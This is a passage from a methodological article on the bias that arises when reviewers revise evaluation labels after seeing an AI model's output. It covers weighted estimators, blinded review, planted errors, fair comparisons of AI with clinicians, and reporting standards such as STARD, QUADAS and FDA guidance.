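The weights work only if the sampling within each group is random. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) sets out to improve correction methods that rest on a similar assumption, known as "missing at random". A researcher who picks doubtful-looking agreements will find more errors per case, but cannot scale the count up to the whole test. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, gives this warning about its own review of 64 outputs, which the researchers had chosen to include many errors. Sampling disagreements more heavily is fine if the team records the sampling rates. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), for example, drew about two disagreements for every agreement when selecting texts for new labels.

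A second reading of agreements also has to count the items on which the second readers agree that the original annotators were both wrong, because the estimator needs that number. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of finding faulty steps in reasoning about audio, two people independently checked 200 randomly chosen items on which two AI annotators had agreed. The two people agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the AI labels are reliable, but the two people could have agreed with each other that both AI annotators were wrong.

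### How uncertain the correction is

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate of the total number of shared errors. With half of the agreements reviewed, the 95% interval for that total is 5 to 19, which puts the model's accuracy on these 1,000 cases between 89.1% and 90.5%. This accuracy range is narrow enough for most purposes, and narrower than the uncertainty about how the model would do on another 1,000 cases.

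Sensitivity is much less certain when positives are rare. Suppose the model found 60 patients with a disease, and review of the disagreements shows that it missed ten more. Its apparent sensitivity is then 86%. If there are also ten shared errors, and all of them are missed patients, the estimate falls to 75%, with an interval of 67% to 80%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how unreliable this correction can be with a smaller sample. In their invented example, 400 patients have a normal scan, 40 of them have a biopsy anyway, and five of those 40 have cancer. The correction counts each of the five as ten patients, which lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 91% to 57%.

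| Cancers found in the 40 biopsies | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

The 95% interval for 5 out of 40 is 4% to 27%, so a repeat of the study could easily find two cancers instead of five. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study of cervical screening that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the sampled negatives had disease. A single missed case among them would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

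Standard sample-size calculations can give a sample too small to estimate a low shared error rate. *IncompeBench* (2026), a music-search test, used the formula *n* = *Z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² to choose 385 items for its human review, which the reviewers scored blind to the model's labels. That sample is large enough to estimate a proportion near 50% to within 5 percentage points, but this margin is too wide for a shared error rate of about 1%. To estimate a rate of 1.2% to within half a point, the formula gives about 1,850 cases, or about 570 of the 820 agreements after adjusting for the size of the test.

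Few hospitals can spare that much expert time. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, a study of blood clots in the lungs, used 5,042 scans. Blinded radiologists reviewed all 93 scans the AI had called positive and a random 107 of the 4,949 it had called negative. The team chose to review 200 scans in total partly to protect the radiologists' work–life balance. To calculate results for the whole set, the team assumed that every unreviewed negative was correct. The weighted estimator would instead count each missed clot among the 107 as about 46.

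The correction also assumes that the reviewers are right, and even a small error rate among them can greatly distort the result. If they wrongly overturn 1% of the correct agreements in the sample of 410, they will report about nine shared errors instead of five, and the team would estimate 18 in total. Sending only the overturned cases to another reviewer would repeat the original problem on a smaller scale, because that reviewer could lower the count but never raise it. The second batch should also include some agreements that the first reviewers upheld, again without saying which are which.

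### A protocol fixed in advance

A blinded team can still bias the result afterwards by choosing which cases to count or how to treat ambiguous ones. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, limited that freedom by fixing their protocol and main outcome before anyone adjudicated a case. They were comparing JEV, an AI system that grades other models' answers without explaining its verdicts, with GPT-6 Astra, another AI grader that costs 277 times as much.

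The team took 990 items from three public tests. One member adjudicated all 163 items that either system got wrong according to the tests' own labels, along with 20 controls that both got right. The adjudicator saw no labels or system outputs and did not know which items were controls. For some items that asked which of two responses was better, the researchers also swapped the order of the responses so that the adjudicator could not infer anything from position. The adjudicator could answer that both responses were acceptable, that neither was, or that the question could not be settled.

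| Test | Disputed items decided for JEV / GPT-6 / neither | JEV's lead on the original labels (points) | JEV's lead after adjudication (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 5 / 17 / 7 | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| JudgeBench | 1 / 57 / 11 | −14.6 | −16.0 |
| HaluEval | 2 / 8 / 0 | +0.8 | −2.5 |

The difference between two systems' scores does not depend on unreviewed items where both gave the same answer, because changing the label would raise or lower both scores equally. A team that only wants to know which of two models is more accurate can therefore concentrate on the items where they differ, provided that its reviewers are reliable.

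On HaluEval, which tests whether evidence supports an answer, JEV and GPT-6 both contradicted the original label on 26 items, and the final decision favoured them on 24. Substituting the decisive human labels raises JEV's accuracy from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%. But the adjudicator saw only six of the 204 HaluEval items whose labels matched both systems' answers. All six labels held up, but with so few checked, the true error rate among such labels could be as high as 46%. Li and colleagues therefore present the corrected accuracy as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the result depends on the labels, rather than as a new score.

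Across the three tests, the adjudication confirmed 18 of the 20 control labels and was inconclusive on the other two. This is reassuring, but 20 labels are too few to measure the error rate among the agreements.

The team also departed from the study's protocol and disclosed this. A second person was supposed to judge every item, but the team used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. An author then decided the 39 items on which the person and Claude differed, after seeing the overall results but not the labels of individual items. Mistakes that the person and Claude shared were not reviewed further, so the adjudication itself included a small discrepant analysis. The RewardBench result is the weakest because agreement between the person and Claude was low there (kappa 0.29). The large gap on JudgeBench is much harder to attribute to the adjudication, because the gap is nearly the same with the original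 labels.

### Labels made without the model

An arm labelled without the model's output, like the pathologists' 196 reports, shows how much the output changes the labels. The most useful comparison is between the model's scores on the two sets of labels, but it needs many cases. Suppose the two sets differ on 20 of 200 cases, and the model agrees with the labels made with its help in 13 of those and with the other labels in 7. The model then scores 3 percentage points higher on the labels made with its help, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The same proportions in 1,000 cases (65 against 35) would be strong evidence of a real difference.

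If the unaided arm covers the whole test set, the team can use its labels as the reference. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists read 229 CT scans without access to the AI's output. They looked again after seeing the output, but the team used that second look only to explore the errors. Dang and Gao (2026), in *Safety-constrained and runtime-assured LLM multi-agent decision making for intelligent vehicle systems*, had AI-drafted labels for 150 driving scenarios but hid them from both reviewers. The reviewers differed on at least one detail in 64 scenarios, settled these by discussion, and froze the labels before any system ran on the test set. This design keeps the models out of the reference, but it requires two full expert readings and loses any corrections that a model might have prompted.

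A less resource-intensive compromise is to ask reviewers to record a judgement before they see the model's output. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags with the image, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. The last two rows of the table cover only findings on which experts usually agree.

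| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The differences are small, and so is the study, but they are in the expected direction. The radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's output later changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, or about 5% of those that had conflicted with the AI. Since the AI was more accurate overall than the radiologists, they probably kept some mistakes that it could have corrected.

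In a larger randomised experiment, Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers descriptions of classroom problems with six sound and six misleading AI recommendations. When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of ending with the right answer (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6), compared with those who did not answer first. When the advice was sound, they had 0.82 times the odds. This difference was not significant, but the confidence interval (0.60 to 1.13) does not rule out a real loss.

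In a label review, the provisional judgements that reviewers make before seeing the model's output are valuable in themselves as blinded second labels. If the team saves them, it can score the model against both the provisional and the final labels. The difference between the scores measures how much seeing the output changed the result, but not whether the changes were right.

### Hidden sources and planted corrections

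When reviewers need to see the competing answers, for instance to choose between two detailed reports, the team can hide which answer came from the model. Kisel and colleagues did this by showing annotators four unlabelled answers in random order. This prevents reviewers from favouring or rejecting an answer because a machine produced it.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* tested whether cardiologists reviewing heart scans could tell if the initial measurement came from AI or from a sonographer, the technician who performs the scan. Across 3,495 scans, they guessed right for 32%, guessed wrong for 24% and were unsure about the rest. Bang's blinding index, on which 0 means perfect blinding and 1 or −1 means none, was below 0.1 in both the AI and sonographer groups. Senior radiologists were also unable to identify AI material in *Deep learning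 approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*.

The cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's measurements and 27.2% of the sonographers'. Trust in AI is unlikely to explain the difference, because they guessed the source poorly. But they saw an initial number in both groups and could have anchored on it, so the trial does not show what they would have measured unaided. Hiding the source is easy when the answers are numbers or short labels, but harder with written reasoning, because the style may reveal that a model wrote it.

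To measure how often reviewers accept bad suggestions, a team has to insert some deliberately. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *MQM Re-Annotation* with professional translators who mark errors in machine translations. The translators edited an existing set of marks without knowing whether it came from themselves, a colleague or an automatic system.

| Source of the existing marks | Deleted or changed, Chinese–English | Deleted or changed, English–German |
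|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 19% | 17% |
| Another translator | 38% | 33% |
| An automatic system | 52% | 53% |

People altered more than one in six of their own marks on a second look (first row), which is a useful baseline for any revision study. In one document for each language pair, Riley and colleagues also planted false marks on words that none of three annotators had marked. The translators kept an average of 12.8% of these in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. The medians were lower (8.8% and 13.5%), and one translator kept 78.8%. A team that relies on a single reviewer could happen to choose that person and would not find out without a test like this.

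The results of such a test make an acceptance rate easier to interpret. Rearranging the earlier formula, *a* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*, gives the share of flagged cases in which the model was right:

*q* = (*a* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Suppose a reviewer accepts 43% of all the model's corrections (*a*) and 95% of the right ones (*h*). If the reviewer accepts 12.8% of the wrong corrections (*f*), the model was right in about 37% of the disagreements. If *f* is 24.8%, that share falls to about 26%. A team can measure *h* in a similar way by taking cases with a verified label, showing the reviewer a wrong "original" label, and offering the verified one as the correction.

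Planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. Riley and colleagues placed theirs on random words, which should be easier to reject than a plausible mistake backed by an argument, so the real *f* could be higher. Planting too many errors may make reviewers more suspicious than they would be in an ordinary review, but planting too few makes the estimate imprecise. For example, if reviewers accept ten out of 40, the 95% interval is 13% to 41%. The team also needs cases with verified answers and has to remove the planted corrections before it uses the labels.

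### A second model or a fresh test set

Flagging cases with one model and scoring another takes almost no extra effort, but it helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Li and colleagues found that JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items on which JEV was completely certain. They also cite work by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three other inexpensive models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels, as most were in the HaluEval adjudication, so a team should measure how often the two models make the same mistakes using labels made without either model.

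An AI judge may favour a system from its own model family. *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* used a judge from the same family as one of the four systems it scored. The paper discloses this and reports that the judge did not favour that system, though the judge scored only 51 items. The flagging model should also not see the original label, because a model can drift toward an answer it has been given, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

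Using a fresh test set limits the bias further. The team uses the disputed cases to find unclear instructions, rewrites them, and has people label new cases without seeing any model's output. The model then has no influence on which cases people review or on what they see. The knowledge-graph study shows why the cases should be new. Its two experts at first agreed on only 55% of the 51 items. They agreed on 92% after rescoring the same items under written rules, but they might have remembered the earlier disputes. On 100 new items under the same rules, they agreed on 94%, so the rules themselves seem to have improved agreement.

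The experts disagreed on six of the new items and left those disagreements unresolved. The paper reports the systems' precision across all 151 items as 91.4% if an item counts as correct only when both experts accepted it, and 95.4% if one was enough. Reporting both figures avoids a tie-breaker and shows readers how much the unresolved items could change the precision estimate.

The labelling instructions can carry a model's influence into even a fresh set. Suppose the reviewers of the rheumatology abstracts had read the models' justifications, decided that dietary supplements are not drugs, and written this into the rules. Every new label would then follow the models' reading, even though nobody labelling the new abstracts had seen a model's answer. This is fine if the researchers need the narrow definition. But they should choose the definition based on the study's purpose, preferably with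 someone who has not seen the models' arguments, and test any older model or human reader under the same rule.

Testing on new cases takes considerable work. In the 1,000-case example, reviewing every disagreement and half of the agreements takes 590 readings per reviewer, while a new test set of the same size takes 1,000, plus the work of collecting the cases. A smaller set takes less work but gives a less precise estimate. With 300 new cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the 95% interval is about 3.4 percentage points either way. That may be too wide to separate two similar models, but it is narrow enough to show that a revised reference has inflated a model's accuracy by 8 or 10 points.

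## Comparing AI with clinicians on a revised reference

When a study compares a model with clinicians, changing one label can raise the model's score and lower the clinicians'. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, for example, NHS pathologists in Wales diagnosed 848 cases without AI, and reviewers then re-examined those where the software's result differed. The reviewers concluded that the pathologists had missed eight lesions: one cancer and seven cases of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer.

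The revised reference contains 98 cases of metaplasia, of which the software found 93. If the reviewers only added cases, the original reports contained 91, of which the software found 86. Its sensitivity rose only from 94.5% to 94.9%. The pathologists' sensitivity was 100% by definition when their own reports were the reference, and it fell to 92.9% (91/98) after the revision. The software therefore went from 5.5 percentage points below the pathologists to 2 points above them. All seven corrections may be right, but the reviewers knew what the software had flagged, and several of the paper's authors work for the company that makes it.

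Here the clinicians being compared had also made the original labels, so each accepted correction counted twice, as in the earlier formula for the model's lead. Comparing the model with other clinicians avoids this double counting but does not remove the bias. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, suppose a second group of clinicians is 90% accurate, the same as the model and the original labelers, and makes errors independent of both.

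| How the team makes the reference | Model | Label-makers | Other clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original labels | 82.0% | 100.0% | 82.0% |
| Reviews the model's disagreements without mistakes | 91.0% | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| Reviews the model's disagreements, accepting all its right answers and half its wrong ones | 95.5% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Reviews both the model's and the other clinicians' disagreements without mistakes | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% |

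On the original labels, the model and the other clinicians tie, which is the correct result. Reviewing only the cases where the model disagreed with the label gives the model a false lead of 1.8 points, even with a perfect reviewer. The model still gets credit for the ten errors it shares with the label-makers, and the other clinicians are marked wrong on the nine of those cases that they got right. With the more credulous reviewer, the false lead is 9.9 points. If the team also reviews the cases where the other clinicians disagreed with the label, the two tie again.

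Keeping the original labels can also be unfair to the model. Comparison clinicians who trained in the same way as the labelers probably share some of the labelers' mistakes, which gives these clinicians an undeserved advantage.

A fair comparison therefore has four conditions:

- The comparator clinicians did not help to set the reference.
- They and the model had the same information.
- Both sides had the same right to have a disagreement with the label reviewed.
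- The team treated doubtful cases in the same way for both.

### When the reference depends on the comparators

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is non-binding US guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in scans. It advises that a study should not assess the performance of the clinicians who set its reference, but a study that follows this advice can still favour the clinicians it does assess.

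*Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* (Onur, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared three experts with five AI systems, all free consumer versions. Both groups judged from ultrasound images whether the anaesthetic injected to numb the chest wall had spread properly in 115 heart surgery patients. A fourth, more senior expert set the reference after seeing the images and the three experts' labels, but not the AI systems' answers.

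The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores about 50%. They also compared the AI systems and the experts directly with each expert's labels.

| | Against the senior expert's reference | Against individual experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| The three experts | 76.9–91.9% | 57.7–72.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.9% | 55.4–64.9% |
| The other four AI systems | 44.6–53.5% | 42.3–53.9% |

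The experts agreed with the reference much more than they agreed with one another. In all 115 cases, the reference matched the majority of their three labels, so each expert in effect had one of three votes on the right answer. If three people tossed coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, while a fourth person tossing a coin would match it 50% of the time. The experts were not guessing, since they were unanimous in 70 cases and chance would produce about 48. But because each expert's own label helped set the reference, a score of 77% against it is much less impressive than it looks.

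Onur and colleagues state that the match with the majority is not independent validation and that the study cannot establish that the experts were more accurate. Some of the rise in the experts' scores may be deserved, because a majority of three is probably right more often than one person. But a skilled AI system should also score higher against a better reference, and among the AI systems only Kimi's score rose noticeably.

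Five other patients had received no injection, so the correct answer for them did not depend on anyone's judgement. The four human readers always recognised that there had been no injection, while 17 of the 25 AI answers reported at least some anaesthetic. These image sets contained no pictures of a needle, which probably made them easy for an experienced reader. Together with the direct comparisons, they still suggest that the experts were better than most of these AI systems, though by less than the headline scores imply. Kimi's agreement with individual experts overlapped with the experts' agreement with one another, so it is much less clear how far behind them it was.

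### The same information

If clinicians and a model worked from different records, scoring both against a revised reference doesn't show which is better at reading notes. Suppose clinicians read a patient's full chart and record that the patient lives in a nursing home. The model gets only an admission note that doesn't mention the home, and answers "no". A reviewer who sees only the note will probably agree with the model, so the clinicians' correct answer will be marked wrong. A reviewer who sees the full chart will keep the clinicians' label, and the model will be marked wrong for missing a fact that wasn't in its note.

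Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*. They evaluated software that recommends whether a patient with leaking blood vessels behind the retina needs another injection. The software used only the current eye scan, while the clinicians also had earlier scans, eye-test results and notes. The software and the clinicians disagreed on 72 of 429 scans. Senior specialists regraded those 72 scans, and 25 of the scans on which the two had agreed, without knowing either decision. The reference used the specialists' judgement of the full record.

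The software scored 85.5% on this reference. The clinicians' reported score was 93.2%, although the 13 decisions that the seniors reportedly reclassified would imply 97.0%. The clinicians did better on either figure. This shows that the software with one scan did not match clinicians with the whole record, which matters in practice, but it does not show that the software is worse at reading scans.

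In an exploratory analysis, Rothaus and colleagues tried to correct for the software having less information than the clinicians. They had already excluded 17 scans for reasons unrelated to disease activity, such as patients refusing treatment. They then removed 19 more because the image was poor or the seniors had needed information that the software lacked. The software had been wrong on all 19, so removing them necessarily raised its accuracy, from 88.6% to 92.9%. The team identified these problems during the regrading, which covered few of the scans on which the software and clinicians had agreed. The analysis therefore kept most of the scans on which the software lacked information but happened to be right.

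A fairer comparison would give clinicians only the single scan too. The seniors judged each regraded case from the current scan alone before they saw anything else. Similar judgements on a random sample of scans would show how well clinicians do with only the information the software has.

### The same right to a review

A review can be one-sided even when the evidence is excellent. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* presents 11 selected cases in which the AI flagged a fracture on a chest X-ray, the radiologist's report did not mention it, and the patient had also had a CT scan that could confirm it. The CT scan protects against a reviewer who trusts the AI too much. But cases selected this way can reveal only fractures that the radiologists missed, not ones that they reported wrongly or that both they and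 the AI overlooked. The researchers reasonably used the 11 cases as illustrations, but adding them to the reference would have biased the comparison.

Reviewing both sides' disagreements with the label is practical when there are few comparators. In the 1,000-case example, reviewing the disagreements of the model and one other group takes 270 reviews, compared with 180 for the model alone. With ten comparator clinicians, each 90% accurate and making independent errors, the model or at least one clinician would disagree with the label in about 72% of cases. It would then be simpler to have blinded reviewers relabel every case.

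### Doubtful and skipped cases

The knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues compared students with and without AI, but its figures can also be used to compare the classifier with the unaided students. On the public repository's labels for all 50 images, the classifier was right 70.0% of the time and the students 60.4%, a lead of almost 10 points for the classifier. On the expert panel's labels, with the 23 doubtful images left out, the classifier scored 77.8% and the students 78.4%.

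This does not mean that the students had caught up. Of the 27 remaining images, 21 showed disease, so accuracy depended mostly on sensitivity.

| 27 clear images, panel's labels | Classifier | Unaided students |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.4% | 79.9% |
| Specificity | 100.0% | 72.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.7% | 76.4% |

On balanced accuracy, the classifier is again 9 points ahead, but half of that measure is calculated from six healthy knees. Keeping the doubtful images also leaves the comparison unresolved, because the classifier would score 70% if they all counted as healthy and 60% if they all counted as diseased. The team has to choose a rule before seeing the scores, because the choice can change who appears more accurate.

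Some questions have no single right answer. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss AI models that grade the clinical texts of other AI systems, and distinguish two kinds of disagreement among clinicians. If clinicians disagree about whether a note includes the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made an error that should be corrected. But they can reasonably disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and in that case the comparison should show whether the AI falls within the range of their judgements.

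To find that range, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that several clinicians rate the same cases separately under the same instructions, without seeing the AI's scores. They cite an audit of urology consultations in which three urologists agreed so little that the AI's measured accuracy depended on which of them supplied the reference.

Teams also treat the two sides differently if they let only the AI skip hard cases. In the eye study, the software scored 92.3% when it passed the 21.6% of eligible scans with intermediate scores to a human. The clinicians scored 93.2%, but they had decided every case. A fair comparison would score the clinicians on only the 323 scans the software decided, or let them pass on their own hardest fifth.

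### The South African hospital cases

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from late 2025 with doctors at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 patient records and agreed on their own diagnoses before evaluating those of the ward doctors and a model. A jury of three language models then scored the ward doctors' and the ten models' diagnoses from 1 to 5 against the panels' diagnoses.

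*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panels disagreed with the ward doctors in 137 of 300 cases. In the 139 cases chosen largely at random, the models averaged 3.20 and the ward doctors 2.63. The other 161 were cases on which the models and the ward doctors had disagreed most. The FDA guidance advises against adding cases to a test based on the software's own performance, but the models' lead was nearly the same in these cases (3.01 against 2.39).

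The models' lead over the ward doctors is partly due to record-keeping. The score included a list of alternative diagnoses, which busy ward doctors often had not written down. On the diagnosis alone, the models' average lead in the 139 cases was about 0.37 points, compared with 0.57 on the full score. Even so, this comparison meets the first condition well, because neither the models nor the ward doctors had influenced the panels' diagnoses.

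The comparison with the panels is much weaker. The team selected the 20 cases, half from internal medicine and half from paediatrics, in which the models' diagnoses differed most from the panel's. The two most senior panels diagnosed these patients again with access to the models' and the first panel's answers. Their diagnoses became the new reference for the 20 cases, and the jury scored all the answers against it.

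| | Mean score on the 20 cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (highest model) | 3.29 |
| Average of the ten models | 2.93 |
| First expert panels | 2.57 |
| Grok 4.1 (lowest model) | 2.48 |
| Ward doctors | 2.25 |

Nine of the ten models scored higher than the first panels, but the estimated probability of a real advantage exceeded 95% for only two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper does not report how often the seniors sided with the panel, the models or neither. Bassett and colleagues concluded that some apparent model failures were probably panel errors. They kept the first panels' diagnoses as the reference for their main results, and they call the 20-case comparison only indicative because of how they chose the cases.

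That conclusion is plausible, but the result does not show that the models were better diagnosticians than the panels. When several models agree and contradict a panel, the panel is more likely than usual to be wrong, so the panels could be wrong in most of these 20 cases and still be more accurate than the models across all 300. The seniors may also have anchored on the models' answers, or given extra weight to their colleagues' answers. Rouillard and colleagues found no sign that the jury favoured models from its members' own companies, but that test cannot show whether the jury preferred diagnoses written by models to those written by doctors.

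While analysing the 20 cases, the team also discovered that the models had received the radiology reports as images too small to read, whereas the panels had readable copies. The team reran the models with legible reports, and most of their scores rose. Rerunning them was fair, but the seniors had presumably seen diagnoses from the earlier run. Some of the 20 disagreements may therefore have arisen because the models could not read a report, rather than because either side had misjudged the patient. But if the seniors did see the earlier diagnoses, anchoring on them would explain less of the models' lead, since the jury scored the diagnoses from the rerun.

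The team could have strengthened this comparison by asking the seniors for a provisional diagnosis and mixing in control cases.

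## What a study should report

Readers can see the limits of the 20-case comparison because Bassett and colleagues explained how they chose the cases and what the senior panels had seen. Without such details, readers can't tell a sound revision from a biased one. Plenty of advice has been published on reporting a reference standard, but little of it deals with reviewers who read a model's reasoning before they change a label.

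### Guidance and checklists

None of the documents described here is binding law. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) deals most directly with revised labels. It is for companies that want to market a diagnostic test with two possible results. Its "should" means "recommended", and companies may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

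Researchers have also written reporting checklists. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain a 30-item list in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people and extended the list to AI with 18 new or modified items in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Only four of the 18 modify old items, and *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that goes through the list item by item, shows that none of those four concerns the reference standard. The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* is a separate list.

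QUADAS-2 is a set of questions that systematic reviewers use to judge whether published studies are biased. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* reproduces the questions. The wording for STARD-AI in the table comes from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

| Document | Status | Content on who saw what when the reference was set |
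|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2007 | Non-binding guidance for companies | A reference standard takes no account of the new test's result |
| STARD 2015 | Checklist for authors | Whether clinical information and the new test's results were available to the assessors of the reference (item 13b) |
| STARD-AI | Checklist for authors | The same (item 17b), plus who annotated the data, with what experience, and whether during care or afterwards (item 12) |
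| MI-CLAIM for generative AI | Checklist for authors | How the labels arose, with annotators' instructions, experience and agreement, but not whether they saw model output |
| QUADAS-2 | Questions for reviewers of studies | Whether the assessors of the reference worked without knowing the new test's results |

Items 13b and 17b require disclosure but do not require blinding. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues take no position there on whether blinding is desirable, but they warn that a test's accuracy will look too high if the people who set the reference were guided by the test's results.

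Two other STARD items apply to a revised reference. Under item 12b, authors define the categories of the reference standard and distinguish definitions fixed in advance from exploratory ones. If the rheumatology team had narrowed its definition of "drug" after reading the models' justifications, it would have had to report the narrower definition as exploratory. According to the explanation of item 10b, authors who used more than one reference standard should specify which patients received which. For a revised reference, that would mean identifying the re-adjudicated cases.

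A team could still satisfy item 17b with one sentence disclosing that reviewers had access to the model's output. No item in STARD 2015, STARD-AI or the MI-CLAIM list covers whether labels changed after the model had run, or whether reviewers saw only the model's answer or also an argument for it. The FDA's guidance covers changed labels, but it assumes that another diagnostic method resolves disagreements, not a person reading an argument from the system under evaluation.

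*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* is a regularly updated checklist for health care that emphasises transparency and human oversight. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, covers how a study defines its ground truth, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft issued for comment and marked as not for implementation, whereas the 2007 guidance is final.

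Under QUADAS-2, disclosure can count against a study. *Systematic review and network meta-analysis of performance of the Sapporo criteria*, which assessed criteria for an autoimmune clotting disorder, rated one study at high risk of bias because the results of the test under evaluation had informed its reference standard. It gave four others the milder rating of "unclear" because they did not report whether the assessors were blinded. More detail would at least let appraisers see how many labels had changed because of exposure to the test.

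The successor tool, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. Appraisers use it to judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of the study as a whole (*Quadas-3*, 2026). If a paper reports a model's scores on both the original and the revised labels, appraisers could therefore rate the two scores differently. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* notes that, for comparisons between a model and clinicians, current guidance pairs QUADAS-3 with QUADAS-C, which adds questions about the comparison.

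### Why the FDA rejects revised tables

In its 2007 guidance, the FDA advises companies not to calculate sensitivity, specificity or even agreement from results altered by discrepant resolution, and not to present the revised two-by-two table in their final analysis. It objects that the table's columns have no clear meaning. Some labels come from the original comparison method and others from the resolver, and nobody has tested the assumption that the two original methods are correct whenever they agree.

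The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a true reference standard. For an unbiased estimate, the company also has to apply that standard to at least some of the agreements.

The guidance also advises against using the new test's result to decide which cases get a further comparison test, because the resulting reference standard will probably favour the new test. A study does this when it sends cases to a reviewer because the model disagreed with their labels.

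If there are only two possible answers, resolving the disagreements between two tests with a perfect reference standard gives the correct difference in their overall accuracy in percentage points, as the earlier formula for the model's lead shows. It doesn't show how accurate either test is, so a lead of 2 points could mean half as many errors or only a tenth fewer. The agency takes a stricter position in its guidance, accepting that this method can show which test is right more often but not how much more often.

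### A minimum report

A study in which people revise the labels after seeing a model's output should report ten things. Existing checklists cover most of them only partly or not at all.

1. The scores on both the original and the revised reference, with the original as primary unless the team planned the revision before it saw any scores. Otherwise a team could revise the labels only when the model's first score was disappointing.
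2. The flagging rule. A rule that requires ten runs to contradict the label will find different errors from one that requires a single run.
3. How many cases the team flagged, reviewed and changed. If reviewers looked at only some of the flagged cases, the others kept labels that the team already had reason to doubt.
4. A from–to table of the changes. Readers need the direction of the changes to work out which scores they affect.
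5. What the reviewers saw, and in what order. This includes the original label, the model's answer and its reasoning, and whether reviewers recorded a judgement of their own first. Each of these can affect how often they accept a wrong correction.
6. Who the reviewers were. Readers need to know their expertise and whether they had made the original labels, built the model or served as comparator clinicians.
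7. The reason for each change. An oversight is a human error. A change of definition is not, and the team has to apply the new definition to every case. If the source is ambiguous, no annotator or model could be sure of the answer.
8. Results on a random sample of unflagged cases. These are the only evidence about shared errors. Hawkins and colleagues, who credit the idea to Meier (1998), worked out how to calculate sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals from such a sample without assuming that the two tests make independent errors.
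9. Which models flagged cases and which models the team scored, with their versions. The revised labels may favour the flagging model and others that make similar mistakes.
10. Both versions of the labels, in a form that other researchers can use. They can then rescore the model, or test a newer one, on whichever version they trust.

A study can report most of the numbers in one table. The table below uses the earlier example of 200 scans and assumes that blinded reviewers also read a random quarter of the agreements.

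| Original label | Model's answer | Cases | Reviewed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | Disease | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Disease | No disease | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| No disease | No disease | 144 | 36 | 1 |
| Disease | Disease | 32 | 8 | 0 |

A reader can calculate from this table that the model scored 88% on the original labels and 92% after the disagreements were reviewed. One label changed in the sample of 36 agreements, which corresponds to about four changes across all the agreements and lowers the estimate to 90%. That estimate is uncertain because one change in 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14.5%. The FDA recommends reporting each score as both a fraction and a percentage, with a 95% confidence interval. Fractions are especially useful here because revising labels can change the denominator of sensitivity as well as the numerator.

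### When the original labels are known to be wrong

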